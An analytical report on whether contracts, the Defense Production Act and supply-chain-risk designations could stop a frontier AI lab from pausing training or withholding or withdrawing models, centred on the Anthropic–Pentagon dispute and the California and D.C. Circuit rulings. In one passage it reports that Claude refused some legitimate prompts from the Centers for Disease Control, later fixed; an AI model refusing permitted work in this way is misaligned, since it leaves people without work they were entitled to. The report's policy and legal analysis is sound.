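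The same memo does set a deadline for new models. Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be in military use within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for future purchases. Because the 30 days begin at public release, a lab could pause training or withhold a finished model from the public without missing the deadline. It would miss the deadline if it sold a new model to businesses but kept it from the military.

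A long pause could still hurt a lab when it next competes for a contract. Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He also wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what its makers intend. An official who took that literally would give little weight to a lab's reasons for pausing.

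### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for agencies across the government, has its own AI clause. The first draft, in March 2026, would have severely restricted labs. According to the law firm Baker Botts, it included an "irrevocable" licence for any lawful government purpose, which would have overridden the supplier's own terms of service. Withdrawing a model in the middle of a contract would have been hard to reconcile with that licence.

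GSA narrowed the text after industry objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June draft limited the licence to contracted work and commercially available features, and exempted suppliers from disclosing model weights. That licence would not have entitled an agency to a model the lab had not released.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September. It covers purchases in which a language model is a "material feature" and handles government data, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, so it does not apply to the Pentagon's separate prototype agreements.

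GSA's new AI contract terms let the government stop using a model "at any time", FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports, whereas the June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. The supplier's duties that MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* lists concern data protection, human oversight and prompt reports of security incidents. None requires the supplier to keep a particular model running. An older GSA clause on commercial software terms is stricter. It bars a supplier from suspending the government's rights on its own authority unless the contract allows it, and requires the supplier to keep performing while it pursues a complaint.

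The new clause also makes it easier for an agency to leave a supplier. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) says the clause covers notice of model changes, data transfer and planning for the end of a contract. If an agency terminates for cause, the clause caps what the supplier owes for decommissioning at 25 per cent of the affected order's value, though the supplier might also owe other damages.

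### What the terms mean for each kind of pause

The next table assumes that a contract contains the term in question, which has not been shown for most of the labs' agreements. It also assumes that existing models stay in service unless the lab withdraws them.

| Term | Training pause | Withholding a finished model | Withdrawing a model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity of services | No breach | No breach | Handover help for up to 90 days after expiry |
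| Option to extend services | No breach | No breach | Up to six more months of service |
| Essential contractor services | No breach | No breach | Service must continue in a crisis |
| "Any lawful use" | No breach | No breach | Lab can't cut off a lawful use during the contract |
| 30-day target for new models | Clock doesn't start | Clock starts only on public release | Doesn't apply |
| Duty to refine a mission model | Breach if all training stops | Breach if the refined model is the one owed | Possible breach |

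Nearly all the pressure on labs is against withdrawing models they already supply. No clause made public so far requires a lab to train its next base model. If there is such a clause, it is most likely in the deliverables that the government redacted, including the text about OpenAI's mission models.

The Pentagon could write a contract that requires a lab to develop a new model. It regularly pays companies to develop aircraft and missiles that don't yet exist, with specifications and delivery dates. A lab would be reluctant to accept similar terms for a base model, since it can't be sure what a training run will produce. It would more naturally promise to supply new versions when they become available, and pausing development would not break that promise.

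Longer agreements don't necessarily change this. OpenAI's October offer to federal, state and local agencies runs for 27 months, until the end of 2028. The company describes it as long-term access and lists discounts, training and support. Customers who sign up will surely expect better models before 2028, but that expectation doesn't oblige OpenAI to deliver them by a particular date.

The contracts therefore give little reason to think that dependence prevents a training pause. They do support the narrower claim that a lab may have to keep an existing model running for some months after it would like to stop.

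### Writing a contract that allows a halt

A contract could explicitly allow for a safety halt, most simply by listing a halt under the lab's published framework as an excusable delay. The Pentagon would presumably want to attach a fixed version of the framework, because a lab can rewrite its own rules and might otherwise call a commercial decision a safety measure. The lab would then be held to the older version until both sides agreed to change it.

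The lab could promise to keep running its current model, with repairs and security updates, for perhaps two years, while remaining free to stop work on the next one. This would give analysts most of what they need during a training pause. But it would tie up servers and staff on an ageing product, and the Pentagon would have to accept the old models that Hegseth said it couldn't work with. The promise would also be a safety risk if the lab later found a serious danger in the model it had agreed to keep running.

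A notice period is a better way to handle withdrawal. The Pentagon took roughly half a year to replace Claude, so 180 days' notice would probably give it time to switch. But a lab that discovers its model is helping someone attack a power grid can't wait six months. The contract would need a shorter period for emergencies, and someone to judge what counts as one. Letting the lab decide alone would give the Pentagon little protection, but the lab couldn't count on being able to stop if the decision were the Pentagon's. An independent evaluator with a security clearance might be acceptable to both.

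Labs could agree on common notice rules so that no single company looks less reliable than its rivals. OpenAI has said that the Pentagon plans a working group of frontier labs, cloud providers and officials, which would be an obvious place to discuss these rules.

A fallback supplier lets an agency carry on when one lab stops, but the agency has to pay for the second model and keep practising with it. In his memo, Hegseth tells programme managers to buy systems whose parts another company can replace without the main contractor's help, which should lower those costs over time. The lab, however, loses bargaining power. Fudan University argues that using several suppliers weakens any one company's ability to enforce its own usage policies, and the same would apply to a lab that hoped to make the Pentagon take a warning seriously by stopping supply. A fallback also does little for safety if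 the second model has the same dangerous capability as the first.

Escrow goes furthest towards guaranteeing supply. The lab would deposit an encrypted copy of the weights, and the software that runs them, with a trusted third party. If the lab stopped the service, the third party would release the copy to the agency. Commercial software buyers have used similar arrangements for decades in case a supplier goes bankrupt.

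Giving an agency a copy of the product is much riskier for a frontier lab than for an ordinary software company. Every extra copy of the model's weights is another target for foreign spies, and an agency that holds the weights can train the model further and remove its refusals. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's former AI centre, told DefenseScoop that with the raw weights "the government can do a lot more" than with access alone. An Anthropic official told the same outlet that the company does not share its weights.

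Escrow keeps the service running by taking away the lab's ability to withdraw the model. That does little harm if the lab has gone bankrupt or quarrelled with the Pentagon over price. But if the lab stopped because the model was dangerous, releasing the weights would undo the halt. The parties could exclude safety halts from the release triggers, but then the Pentagon would have no protection in the case Michael worried about after the Venezuela raid, when a lab refuses on principle in the middle of an operation.

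## Could the government order a lab to keep training or supplying?

Even if a contract lets a lab stop, the government may be able to use a statute to force it to continue. The most likely one is the Defense Production Act (DPA), the Korean War law that Hegseth named in his dispute with Anthropic.

### The threat against Anthropic

On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until Friday to accept terms that would have ended the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials said that if Anthropic refused, they might exclude it as a supply-chain risk or invoke the DPA and use its software anyway.

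Rozenshtein notes that these threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger and the other that its technology is essential. The Pentagon could answer that a technology can be essential even if its maker is unreliable.

Anthropic refused. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat by the Friday in favour of the exclusion and a government-wide ban. No order under the Act has come to light since, and Harris and Cho list the government's main measures against the company as the ban, the exclusion and the June export controls. The courts have therefore never had to decide whether the Act can compel a frontier lab to do anything.

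Since February the administration has mostly used the Act to help companies. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* describes a June memo that lets munitions firms coordinate through voluntary agreements. Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that the president invoked it in October to offer incentives to the oil industry. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have made the Act a general tool for intervening in the economy.

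In November, the Washington Post reported that Hegseth and his deputy had discussed using the DPA to press the chipmaker Nvidia to take back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law* relays one source's explanation that the government could have forced Nvidia to shift production to military projects. An unnamed Pentagon official said the conversations never happened, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*, and it is unclear whether anyone passed the idea on to Nvidia. The DPA doesn't let the government choose a company's chief executive. If the report is right, officials saw the law as a way to disrupt a company's business until it gave in on an unrelated matter, and they could use it the same way against a lab that paused.

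### How a rated order works

Title I of the Act lets the president require a company to accept a government contract and perform it ahead of its other work. Officials do this through a rated order, a purchase order with a priority rating, a delivery date and a statement certifying it for national defence. Orders rated DX come first, followed by orders rated DO and then commercial work, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures* (2010).

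The company must fill the order regardless of what it has promised other customers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2003), it can't charge extra because the order is rated. It normally has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, though an emergency order can set a much shorter limit. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so a lab might have to require its cloud company to reserve servers for the Pentagon's work.

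The regulation lets a company refuse an order on several grounds. According to the text reproduced by FEMA, the federal disaster agency, a supplier may reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform. It may also refuse to supply an item it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. If it has sold some, the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) obliges it to accept orders up to the amount sold in that period. The supplier must treat its customers alike when it uses any of these grounds, and the Commerce Department can override them. Separately, a company must reject a delivery date it can't meet and offer the earliest one it can.

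A company that wilfully refuses a valid order commits a crime, punishable under the Act by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $10,000 about every five seconds, so executives would worry more about prison. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. A lab that defied it would be in contempt, and the court could fine it more than the Act's maximum.

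In return, the Act protects a company from damages or penalties for complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. For example, a business whose service slowed because the lab served the Pentagon first could not recover damages from the lab. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1996, in a case about companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under compulsory orders, that this protection doesn't require the government to pay if something goes wrong. Still, a lab holding back a model partly for fear of lawsuits would have less to fear if the government ordered it to supply the model.

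Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. During the Korean War, the government used this power to ration aluminium and copper. Presidents have barely used it since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, so there are few precedents for either side.

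One of the Act's conditions probably wouldn't apply to an order for a single lab's model. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) says that the president must find a material to be scarce and essential, and must find that defence needs can't otherwise be met without hardship in the civilian market. The statute applies this condition to controlling the general distribution of a material among civilians, and a lab can supply its model to the Pentagon without taking it from anyone else.

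### How long the Act will last

At the start of December 2026 the Act is in force, but most of it expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December, and Trump signed the stopgap funding law in early September. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the authorities the law extended. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes another round of temporary extensions as one likely outcome.

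The Act has lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The law firm Haynes Boone, in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, explains that agencies can't award new rated contracts during a lapse. Existing rated contracts continue, and agencies can arguably place new rated orders under them. So a lapse this month might protect a lab without a rated contract, but probably for only a few weeks.

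A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 but allow Title I orders only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August. The new limit would protect labs less than it seems, because the president can declare a national emergency himself.

Politics may restrain him more. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned in February that using the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it. Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that handles the Act, and Democrats will control both chambers from January. An administration that wants to keep the Act for missiles and minerals therefore has a reason not to use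 it against an AI lab.

### Four things the government might demand

The government could most easily order a lab to keep supplying a model that the military already uses. Rozenshtein regards priority access to an existing product as well established, and agencies regularly use it for software. A lab that still sold the model to businesses would have no good ground for refusing. If it had withdrawn the model from everyone, it could object that it no longer supplied the item. But Commerce could override that objection, and a judge would know that the military had been using the same weights a week earlier. A rated order could probably delay such a withdrawal for months.

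*A finished model that the lab has withheld* is harder for the government to demand. If the lab has used the model only internally, the exception for own-use items fits well. The lab's position weakens once it sells access to anyone. When Anthropic supplied Mythos to selected companies, the model arguably became an item that it supplies, and the government could claim at least as much of it as those companies had bought, though it isn't obvious how to measure that for software. So a lab that releases a dangerous model to a few trusted users, which is often the careful choice, gives the government a better claim than a lab that keeps the model to itself. Anthropic doesn't sell its weights to anyone, so a demand for them would face more resistance than a demand for access.

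If Commerce set the own-use exception aside, the government would still have to show that the Act covers a product the company doesn't sell, which lawyers dispute. Baker reports that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security think the government can force a company to accept such a contract, but he argues that Congress would have needed to say so clearly and didn't. The best-known example on the government's side is from 2020, when Trump invoked the Act to have General Motors build ventilators, which it had never sold. But GM was already preparing to make them with a specialist firm, and it signed a contract instead of going to court.

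Whether the government could order a lab to *remove safeguards* depends largely on where the safeguards are. Anthropic's bans on certain uses were terms in a contract. The government could argue that Claude without those bans is the same model on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the president set the terms. Anthropic could answer that it sells nobody an unrestricted Claude, so the government is asking for a new product. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer Rozenshtein cites, thinks neither argument is a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the government has a slight advantage because the Act's wording is so broad.

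Retraining the model to stop it refusing requests looks much more like making a new product. Rozenshtein compares it to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts. But the FBI relied on a much vaguer statute than the DPA, so the government would have a stronger case under the DPA. A lab's own contracts could also weaken its defence. If OpenAI has agreed to refine mission models for the Pentagon, it would struggle to argue that it doesn't offer that service.

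The filters a lab runs outside the model fall between these cases. Switching one off changes what the customer receives but not the weights, and the lab may regard the filter as the only thing that makes the model safe to supply.

An order to *resume training a new model* would be the hardest to justify. The government's best argument is that the Act defines services to include the development of a critical technology item. Rozenshtein counters with the major questions doctrine, under which courts doubt that Congress would grant great power through ambiguous wording. The Supreme Court had just used that doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

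The order would also have to specify what the new model must be able to do and when the lab must deliver it. A lab in a safety pause would presumably offer a date after the pause. The government and the lab would then dispute whether the lab could have delivered sooner, which a judge would find hard to settle.

Lawyers therefore mostly agree that the government can claim priority for a product on sale, but disagree about almost everything else. The government's legal position is strongest against a lab that withdraws a product and weakest against one that pauses training. Grantham-Philips reports in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that some experts considered even the February threat, which concerned terms of use, unprecedented.

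Bullock expects that a lab that received an order would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which can take only days. A lab that wanted to preserve a pause might instead go to court before the deadline to answer. Both routes require a lab willing to fight its government in public. Baker observes that officials can sometimes get what they want merely because the power is available, though the threat alone didn't work on Anthropic. In 1976, a federal appeals court held that informal government pressure could excuse an aircraft maker for putting military work first.

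### What the Constitution adds

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, because Congress had not authorised the seizure and a war abroad did not give the president the power to take over private industry at home. The DPA then allowed the government to requisition property, but Truman's lawyers had thought the procedure too slow. Congress let that part of the Act expire in 1953.

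Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the steel case has become the usual test of presidential power. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised what he does, and lowest when he defies Congress's will. If a lab cited the steel case, the government would reply that Truman had no statute to rely on and Trump has the DPA. That is a good reply for demands that the Act clearly covers. For an order to train a new model, though, the reply assumes that the Act covers the order, which is the point in dispute. If it doesn't, the president is closer to Truman's position.

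A lab could also argue that the order compels it to speak. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognised that some choices made by algorithms are protected expression, though several justices doubted how far that protection extends. If choosing how a model behaves is like editing, forcing a lab to remove the model's refusals makes the lab express values it rejects. The government could point to a 2006 case in which the Court unanimously held that law schools had to admit military recruiters. Hosting the recruiters did not mean the schools endorsed them. Similarly, nobody would think that an answer on a classified network was Anthropic's opinion.

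The speech objection is strongest when the government wants to change how a model behaves. An order to resume training that left every choice about the model to the lab wouldn't dictate any message, so the lab would do better to argue that the DPA doesn't authorise it.

Courts also tend to defer to the government on national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law forcing TikTok's sale or closure, and gave considerable weight to the government's judgement of the danger. The DPA refers to what the president "deems necessary or appropriate", so a judge would be reluctant to second-guess whether the military needed a model, especially during a war with Iran. But this deference mostly concerns facts and predictions. Since 2024 the Court has insisted that judges decide for themselves what a statute means, and the dispute over new products is about what the DPA means.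 Deference has also not always been enough for the government to win against Anthropic. Harris and Cho report that one court permanently blocked a key action against the company on constitutional and procedural grounds, while an appeals court upheld another.

### Other powers of compulsion

A section of the law that governs the military draft lets the president order goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and seize the plant of a company that refuses. The penalties are heavier than the DPA's, at up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine, and the section doesn't expire this month. However, it covers "articles or materials" from a plant, mine or other facility. That wording is an awkward fit for a model that businesses also use, and would better fit a version built solely for the military.

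The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Trump used for his tariffs, covers threats largely from abroad and property in which foreigners have an interest. Presidents mainly use it to block transactions. A lab with foreign shareholders might technically fall within it, but a court that had just narrowed the law over tariffs would probably be wary of reading it to let the government make an American company train a model.

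The government could also try to take control of the firm. It would probably need a new statute, because the DPA no longer includes requisition power and the steel case is still good law. The Constitution would also require it to pay the owners fairly. It could more easily buy shares with the owners' agreement, and the House bill provides for something similar by setting limits on equity investments under the DPA. As a shareholder, the government could argue against a pause without any legal order.

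### Getting good work from unwilling researchers

Even if a court upheld an order requiring the lab to resume training, the lab would need staff to do the work, and the order wouldn't oblige them to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, and courts don't normally make employees perform their employment contracts. The DPA provides for a pool of industry executives who can enter government service in an emergency, but its members are volunteers.

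Some researchers would probably leave. Dennis reported that Google DeepMind engineers have quit over military work, and an order to override a safety pause would be a stronger provocation. Those who stayed could do a mediocre job without visibly disobeying, because training a frontier model involves many judgements about which data to use, when to restart a failing run and whether an odd result matters. A judge can see that a company has failed to deliver a truck, but would struggle to tell whether a model was disappointing because the researchers were reluctant or because they were unlucky.

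A lab needs willing staff to carry out a government order, but some orders require fewer of them than others. Keeping an existing model running takes far fewer people than building its successor. Restarting a training run that stopped halfway also takes fewer, because its data and methods are already chosen. Many researchers might disagree with their employer's pause and be glad to go back to work. If labs automate more of their own research, they will need fewer willing people.

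The government could also avoid the problem by using its allocation power on computing capacity instead of the reluctant lab. It might direct a cloud company to give a willing rival the servers the pausing lab had reserved. That use of the power would also be largely untested, and the cloud company might object, but the paused researchers could not stop it.

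## Could the government punish a lab for holding back?

Even if no order can make reluctant researchers do good work, the government can make it expensive for a lab to stop. In 2026 it barred Anthropic from defence work and tried to cut it off from every firm that sells to the military. That dispute was about limits on use, not a pause, so the court rulings apply to a pausing lab only by inference. There is little other precedent because, as Anthropic pointed out at the time, the government had never before publicly applied the label it used against Anthropic to an American company.

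### From two restrictions to a ban

In autumn 2025, during discussions about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It thought that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

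Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, based on facts that the two sides mostly did not dispute. Starting in December, Amodei and Michael exchanged courteous emails and draft contract terms. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

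When Hegseth delivered his ultimatum on 24 February, he told Anthropic's executives that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". He said their concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, a day before the deadline.

On 27 February, a little over an hour after Trump banned Anthropic's technology from federal agencies, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing capacity and also works for the Pentagon, so the announcement, read literally, would have made it choose between them.

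Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received them the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and said "I think we are very close here".

Hegseth relied on two statutes that let him exclude a supplier from sensitive technology purchases without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. The statutes define a supply-chain risk in similar terms, but the differences between their definitions decided both cases.

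| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Bad motive needed? | Yes | No, according to the appeals court's majority |
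| Result | Anthropic won in California, 27 August | Anthropic lost in Washington, 25 September |

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March. The Washington case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court there. On 8 April, that court refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with the supply of vital AI in wartime. After that ruling, Anthropic was still shut out of defence work, but other agencies and companies could deal with it as before.

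### Why Anthropic won in California

Lin read Section 3252 as a law about covert acts and hacks. Congress passed it out of concern that a globalised technology industry left military systems open to attack, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence, terrorists or other hostile elements. Anthropic had openly stated its terms and argued for them. In Lin's view, a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on particular contract terms.

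Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. Much of the evidence came from the officials themselves. Hegseth complained in his announcement of the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote a four-page memo containing the government's entire rationale, in which he said the risk had grown as Anthropic became increasingly hostile in the press. Yet the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and had given the company top-secret clearance in that time. Lin didn't believe the government's argument that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in silence.

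The official process was also poor. Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. The statute requires a discussion of milder measures, but there was none in the record. Anthropic learnt the factual basis for its designation only after it sued, and Lin held that this breached due process. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's boycott.

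However, Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier and to end its contracts lawfully. A lab that stopped development would have no right to keep the Pentagon as a customer, and an official who wanted to punish it quietly could buy from another company.

### Why it lost in Washington

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation, in the ordinary sense of "manipulate", when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. The judges saw "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but thought them irrelevant. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does,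 not why Anthropic does it".

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* says, citing Anthropic's later petition, that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". This reading is very broad, because it covers what every software company does to its own products.

The two courts also focused on different facts. Lin stressed that the ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons was only a contract term that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Katsas relied on the company's admission that it builds restrictions into the model. Both can be true, because the contract forbids some uses and training separately makes Claude decline some requests. But the government's fear is easier to understand if the restriction is in the model, where an officer might discover it only when Claude refuses.

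The courts disagreed about retaliation. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract dispute, and noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking a deal even though Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years. The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude, and held that a chance to object afterwards was enough when the government needed to act quickly.

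Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a nominee of the first President Bush, dissented. She applied the common rule of interpretation that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it. "Otherwise manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so she would confine it to deceptive or subversive acts. On that reading, Anthropic's good-faith restrictions are not a supply-chain risk. (The Clearinghouse's summary wrongly says she thought the company met the definition.) She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions officials disliked.

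A reasonable judge could side with either Henderson or the majority. Henderson explains the list better, because if any control over a product counts as manipulation, "sabotage" adds almost nothing. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" in this statute and "an adversary" in the other, and presumably meant the change to matter.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, before either the same panel or all its active judges. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor. In *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, Foretek (2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks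 the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

As of the start of December, there is no report that the court has decided whether to rehear the case. Even if it agrees to, the exclusion will stay in force unless the judges also suspend it.

### The case for a predictable tool

The Pentagon's concern applies even if Anthropic means no harm. A unit that plans a rescue around an AI system needs it to work during the mission as it did in rehearsal. If the model refuses a request because its maker has trained it to be more cautious, the soldiers are in as much danger as if an enemy had tampered with it, so for them a test that ignores motive makes good sense.

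Officials also worried that Anthropic might add new restrictions. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the May hearing the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". A supplier with two restrictions this year might add a third after several commands have built their procedures around its model, when it would be much harder for them to switch to another.

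The government had one example of an unwelcome refusal. In 2025 Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected malice. Still, the delay caused by a similar refusal could be fatal in combat.

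Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the same hearing Katsas said the model would remain unpredictable even if Anthropic couldn't shut it off remotely, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The argument from unpredictability is weaker because it applies to every supplier. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model.

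The Pentagon also has more control over the model than its officials first suggested. It tests each new version of Claude before use, on prompts that imitate real tasks, and decides when to install it. If an update proves too cautious, the Pentagon can keep the old version. But no set of tests covers every request that will come up in a war, and testing can't protect the Pentagon if the lab declines to send new versions.

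Michael gave a broader reason in a November television interview relayed by Freedom Bunker. He said Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". Those bans go well beyond the two restrictions in the court case. He may have been describing the company's standing terms rather than the much looser ones it offered the Pentagon. If a supplier's terms did exclude most of the department's contractors, declining to buy from it would be an ordinary business decision.

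### Would a pause count as a supply-chain risk?

No court has considered a pause, so any answer is an inference from the statutes and the two rulings. Each definition requires someone to do something to a product, such as subvert or manipulate its design, distribution or operation, so as to deny, disrupt or otherwise interfere with the product's use.

Withdrawing a model that the military already uses fits Section 4713 best. The lab would be denying the use of a product, and if "manipulate" can mean "control", cutting off the supply probably qualifies. The National Law Review similarly suggests that a firm selling ordinary software could be a supply-chain risk merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

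Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's national security systems. To withdraw one, it would have to rely on its contracts and on the cooperation of the Pentagon or a contractor. The government might still argue that it also needs protection from a supplier that could go to court to get its model back.

The government would find it harder to punish a lab for refusing to supply an upgrade. The model in service still works as before, and it is odd to say that a lab has denied the use of something it never delivered. The government's argument is stronger if the upgrade would have fixed a security flaw, because the lab could then seem to be neglecting a product the military relied on. The lab could largely answer that argument by continuing to fix the old model.

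The government's argument is weakest against a lab that stops training a future model, because there is no product yet to manipulate. All three kinds of pause would probably be safe under Section 3252 if the lab announced them and gave honest reasons, since Lin required covert or hostile conduct.

However, both statutes are about risk, so officials may act on what a supplier might do later. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion because the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might restrict Claude further. Officials could say that a lab willing to stop training under its own safety rules may one day apply those rules to a deployed model. They would be using the pause as evidence of a future risk, so they would not have to show that the pause itself manipulated anything. That argument would be strained, but judges are reluctant to second-guess predictions about national security.

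A lab that paused would also give the government some evidence to use against it. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) describes a November court filing that cited Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI to support excluding the company. A lab would struggle to justify a safety pause without giving similar warnings about its own technology.

The First Amendment would protect what the lab said about the pause much better than the pause itself. Anthropic won its retaliation claim in California largely because officials had publicly tied the punishment to its statements. If a more disciplined administration excluded a pausing lab and cited only the need for reliable supply, retaliation would be much harder to prove.

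The ruling in Washington puts more direct pressure on safeguards than on pauses. The majority treated training a model to refuse requests as manipulation, but labs commonly use such training to make a risky model safe to release. So a lab that released a model with strong refusals would be more exposed under the ruling than a lab that kept the model off the market. The lab releasing the model might weaken the refusals in the military version to stay eligible for defence work.

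### What exclusion costs

The military contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. After the February announcements, more than a hundred business customers asked the company what dealing with it might mean for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence.

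Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 per cent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The estimate comes from a party to the case, though the government offered nothing to rebut it. A loss of $3 billion, for example, would equal about 9 per cent of what the company went on to earn in the first nine months of the year.

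The exclusion that survived is narrower on paper. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The National Law Review points out that this boundary is hard to draw. A contractor may use Claude in its accounting or personnel software, or the same employees may work on both military and civilian projects. Some contractors may remove Anthropic's products from the whole company rather than decide which uses are allowed, so a lab can lose business that the exclusion does not legally cover.

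The exclusion also didn't free Anthropic from serving the Pentagon during the six-month handover. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by keeping Claude while forbidding its contractors to use it.

The Pentagon has a partial answer. If the danger lay in future updates, it could safely keep using a copy it had already tested, and removing that copy overnight during a war would have harmed its own forces. But that answer makes it harder to explain why the matter was too urgent to give Anthropic a hearing first. A lab that tried to withdraw a model might likewise lose its future defence business and still face demands to keep the old model running.

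### How Anthropic fared afterwards

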